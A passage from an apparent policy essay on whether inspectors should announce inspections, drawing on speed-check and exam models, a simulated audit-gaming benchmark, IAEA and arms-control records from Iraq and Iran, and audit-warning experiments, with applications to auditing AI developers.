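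They imagine 100 citizens, of whom half would never commit a crime and half would commit one unless they were certain of being caught. Half of each kind have brown eyes and half have blue. The police can check 50 people and can't tell the two kinds apart. If they check people at random, everyone faces a 50% chance of a check, and all 50 potential criminals offend. If the police instead announce that they will check everyone with brown eyes and nobody with blue eyes, only the 25 potential criminals with blue eyes offend, so the crime rate halves.

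Whether crackdowns help depends on how people respond as monitoring increases. If a little monitoring deters many people and each further increase deters fewer, the police should spread their checks evenly. They should concentrate their checks if a little monitoring deters almost no one but a lot deters many. By this logic, uniform random audits suit an industry where most companies want to comply and need only a small push.

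Eeckhout and colleagues also correct Lazear's policy of never sending police to the unannounced roads. It's usually better to keep some monitoring there, because it may deter the people who are easiest to deter. For an exam, this would mean telling students that part of the syllabus is less likely to come up, without ruling it out.

To test the theory, Eeckhout and colleagues used radar records from the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders between 2000 and 2003. The police there announced in newspapers, on the radio and online that they would check speeds on a particular section of highway within a six-hour window. They didn't reveal which direction of traffic they would check, where they had hidden the radar or how long it would run (about three hours on average). They also ran unannounced checks. They planned the announced checks at least a month ahead and rotated them around the highways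 fairly mechanically, so they probably weren't just targeting the times and places with the most speeding.

Eeckhout and colleagues estimate that the chance that the police were monitoring a driver was 20–24% on an announced section and 1–2% otherwise. After adjusting for traffic, time and other conditions, they find that announcements cut the share of drivers who were speeding by 5–16% on one of the two main highways and by 8–10% on the other. These are relative reductions, so on the second highway about 4.5% of drivers were speeding with an announcement, compared with about 5% who would have been speeding without one. On a third, shorter highway, the estimated reduction was 2–4%, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

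Even these estimates may be less certain than they look. The analysis treats 5.6 million passing cars as separate observations, but the police recorded them in at most 1,238 monitoring periods, and cars in the same period have a lot in common.

Announced checks deterred some speeding, but most of the drivers who would have sped still did, even though they were at least 14 times more likely to be monitored. Real drivers respond much less sharply than the identical drivers in the simple model, who all stop speeding at the same point.

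Speeding didn't fall on other highways during an announced check, which counts against the idea that announcements work mainly by reminding people that speed checks exist. Eeckhout and colleagues argue that few drivers would have avoided the checks by taking slow country roads or travelling hours earlier or later, but their data don't cover those roads, so some speeding may have moved there.

We also can't tell from the records whether announcing the checks was better than keeping them all secret, because the police never tried using the same resources without announcements. Part of the evidence that the policy was a good one is that when the police's budget for issuing tickets more than doubled between 2000 and 2002, they ran about five times as many announced checks but monitored each about as intensively as before. The theory predicts this for police who are using crackdowns optimally.

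### Naming the exam questions

Lazear was mainly interested in school exams, where critics worry about *teaching to the test*, in which teachers and students cover only what they expect to be on the exam. The syllabus corresponds to the roads and the exam questions to the police. A student who doesn't learn an item saves the effort V, but suffers a penalty K, such as a worse chance of getting into college, if that item is on the exam.

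If items are hard to learn and the exam is short, a student who doesn't know the questions may learn nothing. Announcing the questions gets her to learn at least those items. If items are easy or the exam is long, keeping the questions secret gets her to learn the whole syllabus. Lazear uses this to explain why teachers tell young children exactly which ten words will be in Friday's spelling test, while graduate students might know only the general subject of an exam.

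He also works through a case where some items are harder than others. The syllabus has 100 items, the exam has 10 questions, the penalty for each wrong answer is 0.5, and the cost of learning an item ranges from 0 to 1. A student who knows the questions learns any of those ten items that costs less than 0.5. A student who doesn't know them has a one-in-ten chance of facing any given item, so she learns every item on the syllabus that costs less than 0.05. His formulas give these averages:

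| | Items learned if questions are announced | Items learned if questions are secret | Correct answers out of 10 if announced | Correct answers out of 10 if secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Most items are hard** | 2.5 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.03 |
| **Most items are easy** | 7.5 | 9.75 | 7.5 | 0.98 |

When most items are hard, announcing the questions makes the student learn ten times as much. When most items are easy, announcing them makes her learn less but raises her exam score from about 10% to more than 70%. Scores rise in both cases, so a higher score doesn't show that the announcement improved learning.

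Lazear cites research by Daniel Koretz and colleagues on students who switched to a new standardised test. The students did worse at first and then improved, but when they later took the old test again, they did worse than they had before the switch. Both tests covered the same type of material, and the students seem to have learned whichever parts their current test used.

Likewise, if safety evaluators publish the exact requests that a model should refuse, its developer can train it to refuse those and neglect similar ones. Lazear assumes that learning one item doesn't make others easier to learn, which he admits is unrealistic. If training a model to refuse one dangerous request also makes it refuse related requests, publishing the questions does less harm than the table suggests.

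Lazear analyses exams as a way to motivate learning and leaves aside their use as a source of information. An evaluator may instead want to know how a model will behave on untested requests. It then needs questions that the developer couldn't prepare for, and should keep them secret even if announcing them would make the developer do more safety work.

Secrecy is harder to maintain when more depends on the result. In the model, a heavier penalty makes secret questions a stronger incentive, but Lazear points out that it also gives people more reason to find out the questions in advance.

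### Keeping the audit dates secret

A company that reports to a regulator every few months can adjust its reports to the audit schedule. Burnat and Davidson (2026) simulate this in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*. Their 12 rounds represent six years of half-yearly reports under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that covers large online platforms. In each round, the company reports a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score looks better. If the auditor checks that round, it learns the true score and flags any report that differs from it by too much to be sampling noise.

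The simulated company uses one of five reporting strategies:

- *Delay*: it reports the score from two rounds earlier.
- *Drift*: it adds 0.05 to the true score in every round.
- *Cherry-pick*: it makes five estimates of the score and reports the highest.
- *Attrition*: when the true score is below 0.40, it adds 0.05 and bases the report on 100 cases instead of 1,000.
- *Off-audit drift*: it reports honestly in the rounds that it knows the auditor will check, and adds 0.05 in all the others.

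The auditor has five policies to choose from. It can audit once, audit every third round, or audit four rounds drawn at random. It can also audit every third round and reject any report based on fewer than 500 cases. Under the fifth policy, it starts with two scheduled audits and audits every later round once it finds a gap above 0.04.

In the main results, the company knows all the scheduled audit dates, including the random ones, because the auditor publishes the draw. None of the five policies then detects off-audit drift. When the auditor checks four rounds, the company inflates its score in the other eight, and every audit finds an accurate report. The policy that adds audits after a suspicious result does no better, because the scheduled audits never find anything suspicious.

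Burnat and Davidson then keep the random draw private. The company still knows that there will be four random audits, but it can't tell which rounds to report honestly. Burnat and Davidson test two alternative strategies for the company: constant drift, which adds 0.05 in every round, and guessing four audit dates and reporting honestly only on those. The auditor catches the company in all 30 runs of each, after an average of 1.3 rounds for constant drift and 2.1 rounds for guessing. Guessing is a poor strategy because only one of the 495 ways to pick four rounds out of 12 matches all four audit dates.

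However, keeping the dates private makes the company easier to catch without making it more honest. The company that adds 0.05 in every round misreports 12 times instead of eight. Nothing in the simulation would make it stop, because it faces no penalty and keeps the same strategy even after the auditor catches it. Private dates would deter misreporting only if the penalty for being caught were large enough, as in the inspection games.

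Secret dates also don't help against attrition. With 1,000 cases, an inflation of 0.05 is too large to be noise, but with 100 cases it's well within the margin of error. With random dates, the auditor never detects it, but an auditor that requires at least 500 cases detects it at the first audit. Such an auditor would also reject an honest report from a company with only 300 cases, so it would need a rule for small companies.

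All of these results come from synthetic scores that Burnat and Davidson generated. They chose the size of the inflation and the samples so that these strategies would have a visible effect. They didn't fit the simulation to any firm's records, and it provides no evidence about how often companies game their reports. It does show that an auditor can draw dates at random and still lose all the benefit of randomness by publishing them.

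### A rule for each disclosure

For each of the five things an inspector can announce, these results suggest a default and a condition under which the inspector should do the opposite.

| What the inspector could reveal | Default | Do the opposite if |
|---|---|---|
| How often it inspects | Reveal it | The rate is too low to deter anyone, and the inspectee probably overestimates it |
| The date | Keep it secret | Inspections are too scarce to deter violations all year, and the inspectee can't postpone them |
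| The place or target | Keep it secret | Inspections are too scarce to deter violations everywhere, and the inspectee can't move them |
| The test | Publish the standard but keep the questions secret | The questions cover the whole standard, or complying is so costly that secret questions would achieve nothing |
| The consequence of a violation | Reveal it | The inspectee expects a heavier penalty than it would face |

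The exceptions for the inspection rate and the consequence depend on the inspectee being wrong about them, so they are likely to be temporary. A company that gets away with several violations will eventually work out that nobody is checking. An inspector with a low inspection rate would do better to concentrate its inspections on an announced group, if it can find one that companies can't easily leave.

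The exceptions for the date and the target depend on both scarcity and displacement, so the best choice for an AI inspector could differ between commitments. Suppose the inspector has only enough staff to check a few things a year. If a developer has promised to test a particular model before release, naming that model in advance could secure the tests without giving the developer an easy way around them, because the promise applies to that model. A promise to restrict access to model weights, however, applies every day. If the inspector announces when it will check the past week's access logs, the developer can tighten access for that week and relax it afterwards.

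How much the inspector should reveal about the test depends on how much of the commitment it can check. An auditor with a checklist of 15 required documents can publish the whole list, because a company that prepares all 15 has done everything the list was meant to secure. An evaluator who can try only a few hundred of the countless ways to misuse a model should publish the kinds of misuse it will test but keep the prompts secret.

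An inspector can also partly reveal the time, place or target, as the Belgian police did when they announced the road and the six-hour window but hid the radar. An AI auditor could name a quarter and a group of models, then pick the day and the model at random. The company would know it faced a high chance of inspection that quarter, but it couldn't limit its compliance to one day or one model.

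## What has notice of inspection done in arms control?

Nuclear inspectors can already tell a country the period in which to expect an inspection without telling it the day. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries aren't diverting peaceful nuclear material to weapons, under a safeguards agreement that it signs with each country. Paragraph 84 of the standard text, *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, lets the agency make some routine inspections without notice, choosing them by random sampling. Whenever practicable, the agency must also tell the country about its general programme of inspections, including the periods in which to expect them.

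The country therefore knows the policy but not the dates. It also knows the places, because routine inspections cover only "strategic points" the two sides agreed on beforehand. At facilities with little nuclear material, it may also know when no routine inspections remain for the year, since the agency can make at most one a year there. After that visit, the operator is in the same position as von Stengel's inspectee after the last inspection.

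### Notice periods and how far inspectors have used them

Most nuclear inspections come with notice. For routine visits, the standard agreement requires at least 24 hours' notice at facilities that handle plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5%, and a week at most other facilities. According to an IAEA guide for governments (2014), the usual notice is a week, but it can range from none to a month, depending on the facility.

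A *special inspection* is an extra visit the agency can seek when a country's information is inadequate. The two sides must consult first, and the agency normally needs the country's agreement to see additional places. The Additional Protocol, which the agency adopted in 1997 and countries can choose to sign, gives inspectors wider access at short notice. The model text, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), requires the agency to state its reasons and planned activities in writing when it gives notice.

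Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a *challenge inspection* of a suspicious site in another member's territory. Two nuclear treaties allowed short-notice visits to declared bases: the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, and New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011 until it expired in 2026.

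| Inspection | Minimum notice | Use |
|---|---|---|
| **Routine nuclear, announced** | 24 hours or one week, depending on the facility | Regular |
| **Routine nuclear, unannounced** | None | At some facilities, under procedures agreed beforehand |
| **Special nuclear** | No fixed period; as promptly as possible after consultation | Two well-documented attempts, in 1992 and 1993 |
| **Additional Protocol access** | 24 hours; two hours or less at a site that inspectors are already visiting | In use in countries that have accepted the protocol |
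| **Chemical challenge** | 12 hours before inspectors reach the country's point of entry | None known |
| **INF short-notice** | 16 hours before arrival at the point of entry; inspectors named the site later | Regular until 2001, as part of 851 INF inspections of all kinds |
| **New START** | 32 hours before arrival at the point of entry; inspectors named the site later | Up to 18 a year; none after March 2020 |

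The notice period can understate how long the inspected country has to prepare. After chemical inspectors reach the point of entry, the country can take up to 108 hours to let them inside the site's perimeter, so the total warning, including the notice period, could be five days. Within the first 12 of those hours, however, the country must start recording the vehicles that leave the site.

Even unannounced inspections need a lot of advance agreement. At some nuclear facilities, inspectors arrive at the gate and hand over a notification, but the operator must already have a procedure for letting them in. The IAEA's guide recommends field trials, and several countries have changed their laws so that inspectors don't have to wait for a government official.

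Governments have barely used the inspection powers meant for suspected cheating. The Arms Control Association's *On-Site Inspections* found that nobody had requested a chemical challenge inspection by late 2004. Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, counted only two attempts at a special nuclear inspection in his 2010 policy brief *The Case for an Immediate IAEA Special Inspection in Syria*. An earlier Los Angeles Times article, *U.N. Nuclear Inspection*, written soon after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme, counted half a dozen in 20 years. The counts may differ because the standard agreement's definition of a special inspection also covers extra visits after reported incidents, such as a loss of nuclear material.

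*IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, describes both attempts on Heinonen's list. Romania's new government asked for its inspection in 1992 to verify secret work under the previous regime. North Korea refused one in 1993, even after the IAEA's governing board called access "essential and urgent".

Heinonen adds that the board had decided to use special inspections "in rare occasions only". He argues that the agency should read this as a prediction that few countries would need them. A country thinking of cheating could instead read it as an announcement that such inspections would be very rare.

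### Iraq: three days' warning and almost none

Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear material. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme at the same time, part of it near the research facilities the inspectors visited. Outside estimates before the war had put Iraq at least four or five years from enough material for a bomb. David Kay, who led inspections afterwards, told the US Senate that Iraq had been 12 to 18 months away. The inspectors had been checking what Iraq declared, so Iraq could comply at the sites it declared and cheat elsewhere.

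After the war, the UN Security Council gave the inspectors much greater powers. The IAEA dealt with nuclear weapons, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), dealt with chemical and biological weapons and missiles. In April 1991, Iraq submitted a declaration that left out most of its nuclear programme.

Two visits that June show how much a short delay could matter. On 23 June, inspectors asked to enter a barracks at Abu Ghraib where American intelligence had spotted suspicious equipment. Iraqi officials kept them out for three days, and the equipment was gone when they got in. On 28 June, inspectors arrived without notice at a military site near Fallujah. Guards refused to let them in, but some inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving. They photographed it while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. The trucks were carrying parts of calutrons, large machines for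 enriching uranium.

Iraq then amended its declaration, and on 18 July the IAEA's board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement. The IAEA credits its inspectors with discovering the programme, but intelligence agencies helped them, and they were using powers that Iraq had been forced to accept after its defeat.

Surprise also helped inspectors find documents. In September 1991, they entered buildings in Baghdad without warning and found records of work on nuclear weapon design. Iraqi forces held the inspectors in a car park for four days after they refused to give the records back. The Arms Control Association notes that searching for and seizing records was new to arms control, and that inspectors could easily come across secrets unrelated to the treaty.

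Surprise was less useful when a site had an innocent explanation. UNSCOM inspectors visited Al Hakam, Iraq's main biological weapons plant, several times from 1991, but Iraq said the plant made animal feed. The breakthrough came partly from foreign suppliers' records, which showed that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of material for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed. Foreign companies held these records, so Iraq couldn't remove them the way it could clean a factory before a visit. Iraq admitted making biological weapons agents in July 1995. In August, after the former head of its weapons programmes defected, it also admitted putting them into weapons.

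Concealment eventually hurt Iraq too. In 1991 it secretly destroyed many of its banned weapons instead of letting inspectors watch, so it later struggled to show that they no longer existed.

The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and returned in November 2002 under a new body, UNMOVIC, which had replaced UNSCOM. Its head, Hans Blix, told the Security Council in February 2003 that his teams had made more than 400 inspections without notice and had seen no convincing evidence that Iraq knew in advance where they were going. The teams found some empty chemical warheads but no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, and they began supervising the destruction of missiles that exceeded the permitted range.

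Inspectors found no weapons stockpiles in Iraq before the 2003 invasion, and many politicians and journalists assumed they had missed hidden weapons. After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched with more staff, time and access, and reached essentially the same result. The inspectors' finding was therefore informative, partly because Iraq had had so little chance to prepare for the inspections.

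It's harder to say how inspections affected Iraq's behaviour. According to the Arms Control Association, Iraq apparently held back from some illegal programmes because it feared that inspectors would catch it. However, the Iraq Survey Group found no revived nuclear weapons programme even though inspectors were absent for almost four years. Sanctions, import controls, the threat of attack and the possibility that inspectors would return probably also mattered. Iraq did develop one of the over-range missiles while inspectors were away, as we would expect if their presence had been deterring it.

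### Iran: what cleaning left behind

Iran has often had months or years to prepare a site before inspectors could take samples. In *environmental sampling*, inspectors wipe surfaces or collect soil and look for microscopic particles. According to the IAEA's reports on Iran, this has sometimes revealed what happened at a site despite the delay, and sometimes failed to.

In 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency asked to inspect Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran. Iran let inspectors in in stages but didn't allow sampling until August, after workers had substantially renovated one of the buildings. The samples still contained particles of enriched uranium. In October, Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges (machines for enriching uranium) there using nuclear material.

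But inspectors couldn't learn everything they wanted to know from the particles. Some of the uranium was highly enriched, which suggested that Iran might have got much closer to making bomb material than it admitted. Iran said this contamination had arrived on imported second-hand equipment. In 2005, after testing parts from Pakistan, the IAEA concluded that the evidence on balance supported Iran's explanation for most of the highly enriched particles.

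At Lavizan-Shian, a former research site linked to the military, Iran demolished the buildings and removed soil before the IAEA visited in June 2004. The agency's soil and vegetation samples contained no evidence of nuclear material. But the agency warned that finding any would have been very difficult after the demolition, so the result did little to clear Iran of suspicion.

In early 2012, the IAEA asked for access to a building at Parchin, an Iranian military complex. Satellite images then showed demolition, earth-moving and new asphalt at the site. When the agency obtained samples in 2015, they contained two particles of processed natural uranium, too few to show that Iran had used nuclear material there. The agency reported that the work at the site had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened.

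Traces lasted much longer at Varamin, where Iran had demolished most of the buildings in 2004. Inspectors took samples there in 2020 and found particles of processed uranium. They had also found such particles in 2019 at Turquzabad, a warehouse that Iran had emptied in 2018.

Inspectors also need to know that they are in the right place. A Washington Institute analysis describes visits in Iran that depended on agreement about the timing, sites and equipment. Satellite positioning equipment would have confirmed that the Iranians had taken the inspectors to the places they asked to see, but the IAEA chose not to use it, to avoid an atmosphere of mistrust. Iran then presented the lack of findings as proof of its innocence.

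In Iran, the main problem since June 2025 has been access rather than notice. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that month, and inspectors haven't visited the most important ones since. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026 (Arab News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). In November, a senior Iranian official said that inspectors wouldn't see the damaged sites until the war permanently ended and Iran's conditions were met (Khaleej Times, *Iran says will not allow UN inspections of damaged nuclear sites*, 2026).

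Before the bombing, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, fairly close to the 90% needed for a bomb. Environmental samples could show that some of it had once been in a particular tunnel, but not where it is now or how much is left.

### When notice does less harm

Notice harms an inspection when the inspected party can remove the evidence before the inspectors arrive. Iraq could move equipment out of Abu Ghraib in three days. Iran had several months at Kalaye Electric, but renovating a building didn't remove every uranium particle. A week's notice might make no difference for a large reactor, but even two hours might be too much for a computer file.

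In the earlier inspection game example, an inspection had a 50% chance of detecting a violation, and the inspector had to check half of all releases to deter the developer. If notice lets the developer remove the evidence of 40% of violations, the detection probability falls to 30%, and the inspector has to check 83% of releases. If notice lets the developer remove the evidence of more than half of violations, the detection probability falls below the 25% needed for deterrence, even if the inspector checks every release.

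Inspectors can reduce the harm from giving notice by preserving evidence beforehand. At fuel fabrication plants, the IAEA makes random inspections, typically with less than 24 or 48 hours' notice. The operator reports its nuclear material every day through a secure electronic mailbox, then keeps it on site for an agreed period, normally one to three working days. When inspectors announce a visit, the operator has already reported its material and must still have it on site. Records of training runs and safety tests might serve a similar purpose in AI.

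The INF Treaty restricted what the host country could move after receiving notice. Once inspectors had named a base, the host had an hour to stop moving the relevant missiles and equipment out of it, and nine hours to get the inspectors there. At one missile factory in each country, inspectors didn't need to give notice because the treaty let them monitor the gates continuously. American inspectors at Votkinsk in Russia routinely X-rayed missile canisters leaving the factory.

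Cleaning a site can also create new evidence. Satellites recorded the earth-moving at Parchin, and the IAEA treats restrictions on access and unreported changes to a facility's design as possible anomalies, according to UNIDIR. But an anomaly doesn't prove a violation, and a country may accept suspicion to avoid being caught.

North Korea accepted being seen to obstruct an inspection that could have shown how much plutonium it had made. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wanted to examine the fuel in its reactor at Yongbyon. In spring 1994, North Korea removed the fuel without letting them apply their usual checks. The IAEA's board concluded that this prevented the agency from verifying the reactor's history, and how much plutonium North Korea had made remained unknown.

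### What the statistics can and can't show

Nobody seems to have measured how compliance changes when a treaty's notice period gets longer or shorter. The quantitative studies look at related questions.

*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scores the verification rules of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. They did the scoring at a two-day event run by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre in April 2026. The score combines six features, including how deep inspectors' access is, whether they are independent and whether inspections happen automatically. START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, scored highest, at 58.69, and the INF Treaty scored 53.74. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system, scored 18.82.

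Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points more on average than those on low-risk weapons. There were many exceptions, and Wan and colleagues think politics explains them better than danger does. The United States and the Soviet Union could each demand strict inspections because they had similar incentives and capabilities. The researchers chose the weights, and their online tool lets users change them and reorder the treaties. The scores are based only on the text of each treaty, so they don't show whether countries complied.

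In *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions*, Kaplow studies compliance using data on violations of the nuclear nonproliferation regime. He theorizes that a country will comply only if it believes enough others are complying, and that it becomes more likely to cheat if it discovers more cheating than it expected. He reports strong support for this in the data.

Catching a violator can have two opposite effects. It may deter other countries that were planning to cheat, but everyone also learns that cheating is more common than they thought. The basic inspection game leaves out the second effect because it has only one inspectee. That effect could also matter among AI companies, if each is willing to delay a release for testing only when it thinks its competitors will do the same.

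The effect of notice would be hard to isolate even with a much larger dataset. Countries choose which agreements to join, and those that don't plan to cheat have less reason to refuse short-notice inspections. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, say that most experts see the INF and START treaties as a result of better relations between the superpowers, not the cause. Better relations would also have made both sides more willing to comply, whatever the notice period.

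Selection can also work in the other direction. The Security Council gave inspectors extraordinary powers in Iraq because Iraq had already cheated. A simple comparison would then associate the toughest inspections with one of the worst violators.

The other big problem is that the data include only violations that somebody discovered. Suppose 10 of 100 countries cheat when they get a week's notice, and inspectors catch two. Without notice, only five cheat, but inspectors catch three. Abolishing notice has halved cheating, yet recorded violations have risen from two to three. A researcher who counted only recorded violations would conclude that notice improves compliance.

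The IAEA's random inspections offer a better comparison in principle, because announced and unannounced visits can take place at the same facility. But the agency tightly restricts access to its raw inspection data, and it has reported very few breaches. UNIDIR lists eight breaches of comprehensive safeguards agreements that were brought to the agency's board, and several of those involved activities that the countries had never declared.

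### How the record compares with Kilgour and Brams

The IAEA's routine inspections of declared facilities come fairly close to the binding, announced policy in Kilgour and Brams's model. The policy is public, the agency has a legal right to carry it out, and its stated aim in the standard agreement is to deter diversion through the risk of early detection. Iraq before 1991 fits the theory's prediction about weak inspections, because routine visits had almost no chance of finding a programme at undeclared sites.

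Special and challenge inspections are a poor test of the theory. In the model, the inspector commits to checking at a certain rate even when it suspects nothing, whereas special and challenge inspections depend on somebody deciding to accuse a country, and governments can always find diplomatic reasons not to. The lack of challenge inspections for chemical weapons might mean that the threat of one deters all cheating, or that nobody believes the threat.

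The model also assumes that the inspectee cares enough about being caught to comply. In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union built a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, even though the location broke the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences and American satellites were almost certain to see it. According to Podvig and Woolf, the Soviet Union apparently chose the site for convenience. It later admitted the violation and returned to compliance.

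Inspectors can't easily announce the consequences of a violation in advance when politicians have to agree on them afterwards. The IAEA can't physically stop a country from diverting nuclear material, and its main response is to report the country to its members and the UN. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, 13 years after the agency first reported it to the Security Council.

The IAEA's experience with spent fuel gives some support to Kilgour and Brams's claim that both sides can benefit from the inspector's commitment. The IAEA used to keep inspectors at certain reactor sites continuously while operators moved spent fuel into storage. It replaced them with cameras, remote monitoring and unannounced visits. The IAEA says this saved money for itself, the operators and the national authorities without making safeguards less effective. Operators no longer had to wait for inspectors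 before moving fuel, so they had a practical reason to accept visits without notice.

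## Do people comply more when told that they will be audited?

Auditors and tax offices can choose at random whom to warn, whereas nobody can randomly assign treaties to countries. If people who are warned then comply more than people who aren't, the warning is probably the reason. Most of these experiments involve taxpayers, and the warning is usually about the chance or consequences of an audit, not its date.

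### Stolen gravel in Indonesia

An experiment on village roads gives some of the best evidence, because the researcher measured theft without relying on the auditors or the suspects. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied 608 villages on Java that were each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A typical village had a government grant of about $8,800, and a locally elected team bought the materials and hired the workers. Officials could steal by reporting more gravel than they had bought, or by charging for work that villagers had done for free. Government auditors normally checked about 4% of projects.

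In 283 of the villages, officials learned before construction began that auditors would certainly check their project at some point during or after construction. They also learned that the auditors would examine both the accounts and the road, then present their findings at an open village meeting. To show that the threat was real, the auditors visited one randomly chosen village in each warned subdistrict (a group of 10 to 20 villages) during construction.

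After construction, a separate team of engineers dug ten holes at random points in each road to estimate how much material it contained. They collected prices from local suppliers and asked workers about their wages. Olken also built four short test roads to learn how much material is lost when nobody steals any. Missing spending is the difference between what a village said it had spent and what the engineers estimated. Nobody had told the villagers that the engineers would come, so officials had no reason to prepare for them.

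About 27.7% of road spending was missing in villages that weren't warned of an audit, compared with 19.2% in villages that were. One statistical adjustment shrinks this difference from 8.5 percentage points to 4.8, which is small enough that it could be due to chance. When the measure includes extras such as culverts and retaining walls, Olken finds a difference of about nine points with every method. Overall, he estimates that warnings cut missing spending by about eight points, or roughly 30%.

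The threat of an audit seems to have caused this difference, rather than anything the auditors did on arrival. Missing spending was about the same in warned villages that had already been visited as in those still waiting, and the engineers measured all the roads before the final round of audits. Unwarned villages also knew they were in a study and that an observer would attend their meetings, so outside attention alone doesn't explain the difference. Olken's estimates suggest that warned villages spent more on their roads rather than just tidying their accounts, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure.

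Almost a fifth of the money was still missing in villages that were certain to face an audit. The auditors reported a problem in 90% of these villages, but it was usually poor paperwork. In half of them, the daily expense ledger didn't follow the rules. Missing receipts are suspicious but don't prove theft, and prosecutions of village officials were rare. In the inspection game, this corresponds to an inspection probability of 100%, but a low chance of proving a violation and a low penalty. The warning worked best where the village head faced an election within two years. In those villages, Olken estimates that missing spending fell to about 6%.

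Officials hired more relatives in villages that had been warned of an audit. In those villages, relatives of the project's head were about 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road, and relatives of village officials were about eight points more likely. These are large increases, since only 30% of households overall had such work. The auditors didn't check who got the jobs, so officials may have switched from stealing to favouring their relatives. Relatives were more likely to get the better-paid skilled jobs, which fits favouritism better than the other explanation Olken considers, that officials hired relatives because they would work harder. He calls the evidence suggestive.

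Olken also tested public scrutiny by sending hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. Attendance rose by about 40%, but total missing spending barely changed. Missing wages fell by 14 to 22 percentage points, while missing materials, a much larger part of the budget, didn't fall. Workers had a personal reason to check whether officials had pocketed their wages, but each villager had little to gain from checking for missing materials.

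### Letters to taxpayers

Tax offices can warn far more people, but they usually can't check directly who is telling the truth. In 1995 a random group of 1,724 Minnesota taxpayers received a letter saying that the returns they were about to file would be "closely examined". *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit* (Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod) compared how much their tax payments changed from the previous year with the change in a group that didn't get the letter.

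Taxpayers with low and middle incomes paid more after the letter, which suggests that some of them would otherwise have cheated. The effect was much stronger among people with more opportunity to evade. The difference wasn't statistically significant for people who had no self-employment or farm income and didn't pay estimated tax (advance payments on income without tax withheld).

However, the tax that high earners reported fell sharply compared with the control group. Deterrence theory predicts that people who are sure they will be audited will report more, or at worst the same amount. An earlier version of the study, *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance* (Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod, 1998), suggests that high earners might treat an audit as a negotiation.

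For example, a business owner might owe anything between $80,000 and $100,000, depending on how an auditor interprets the rules. Without a letter, she might report $90,000 to make an audit less likely. If a letter tells her that an audit is certain, a higher figure can't prevent it, so she might as well report $80,000 and make the auditor argue for more. This makes sense only if she expects little or no penalty for starting low.

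The negotiation model fits the result, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because the researchers observed only what people reported, not what they owed. Some high earners may have checked their finances more carefully after the letter and found deductions they were entitled to.

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports a much larger experiment with over 40,000 people in Denmark. In the first year, the tax authority thoroughly audited half of them and deliberately did not audit the other half. The next year, it sent randomly chosen people in both halves letters that gave their chance of being audited as 50% or 100%, far above the usual level. *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* (Telle, 2012) describes the letters' effects as positive but surprisingly small. Being audited the year before also had little effect, raising reported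 income by only about 1%.

Danish taxpayers may not have been evading much tax. Telle notes that the Danish audits detected evasion amounting to only about 2.8% of tax liabilities. People can't easily hide wages that their employer reports directly to the tax office, whether or not they receive a letter. A small average effect could therefore include a much larger effect on the income that people were able to hide.

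### What the pooled studies add

*Nudging for Tax Compliance* (Antinyan and Asatryan, 2024) combines 270 estimates from randomised trials of messages to taxpayers, reported in 53 papers. A simple reminder raises the share of people who comply by 2.7 percentage points. Adding information about audits or penalties raises it by another 3.2 points, and adding an appeal to fairness or social norms raises it by another 1.4. In a typical trial, about 25% of people comply without any message, and about 31% comply after a reminder that mentions audits or penalties.

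Nearly half of that increase comes from the reminder, so a study that compares a threatening letter with no letter, as the Minnesota study did, tends to overstate the effect of the threat.

There are several reasons not to apply the 3.2 points directly to audits of companies. More than half of the estimates come from people who were already late with their taxes. "Complying" in these studies means paying, filing or reporting at all, so a person who files a dishonest return can count as compliant. Some of the messages don't mention audits. One in Argentina, for example, warned of late charges and legal action over an unpaid bill. The effects are also strongest in the very short run.

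Antinyan and Asatryan also find signs that researchers selectively report results that are statistically significant or point in the expected direction, so the true average effect is probably smaller. They cite a comparison of behavioural messages and similar nudges across many fields, where the effects in trials run by specialist government units were about one-sixth as large as those in academic papers.

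Finally, most of these messages change what people believe about enforcement without changing the enforcement. In Indonesia, by contrast, the auditors visited every village they had warned. A tax office that repeats the same threat every year without following through can't expect the same response each time.

### A letter to Norwegian importers

Telle's own experiment involves companies. In 2007 Norway's environmental protection agency began enforcing rules on hazardous substances in goods such as toys and electronics from Asia. It had hardly checked the roughly 2,000 importers before. The agency wrote to a random selection of them, saying it would audit more firms and could report serious violations to the police. Within a few months it audited randomly chosen firms, including some that hadn't received the letter.

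The agency found violations in 41% of audits of firms that received the letter and 33% of audits of firms that didn't. This difference could easily be due to chance, and it shrinks to two percentage points after adjusting for the year and the type of firm. But the comparison includes only 327 audits, so the adjusted result is also compatible with the letter having cut violations by as much as 10 points.

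The threat was also vague, since the letter announced more audits without saying how many. The agency had the resources for only about 50 visits a year, plus one or two hundred *self-audits*, in which a firm fills in the agency's form itself.

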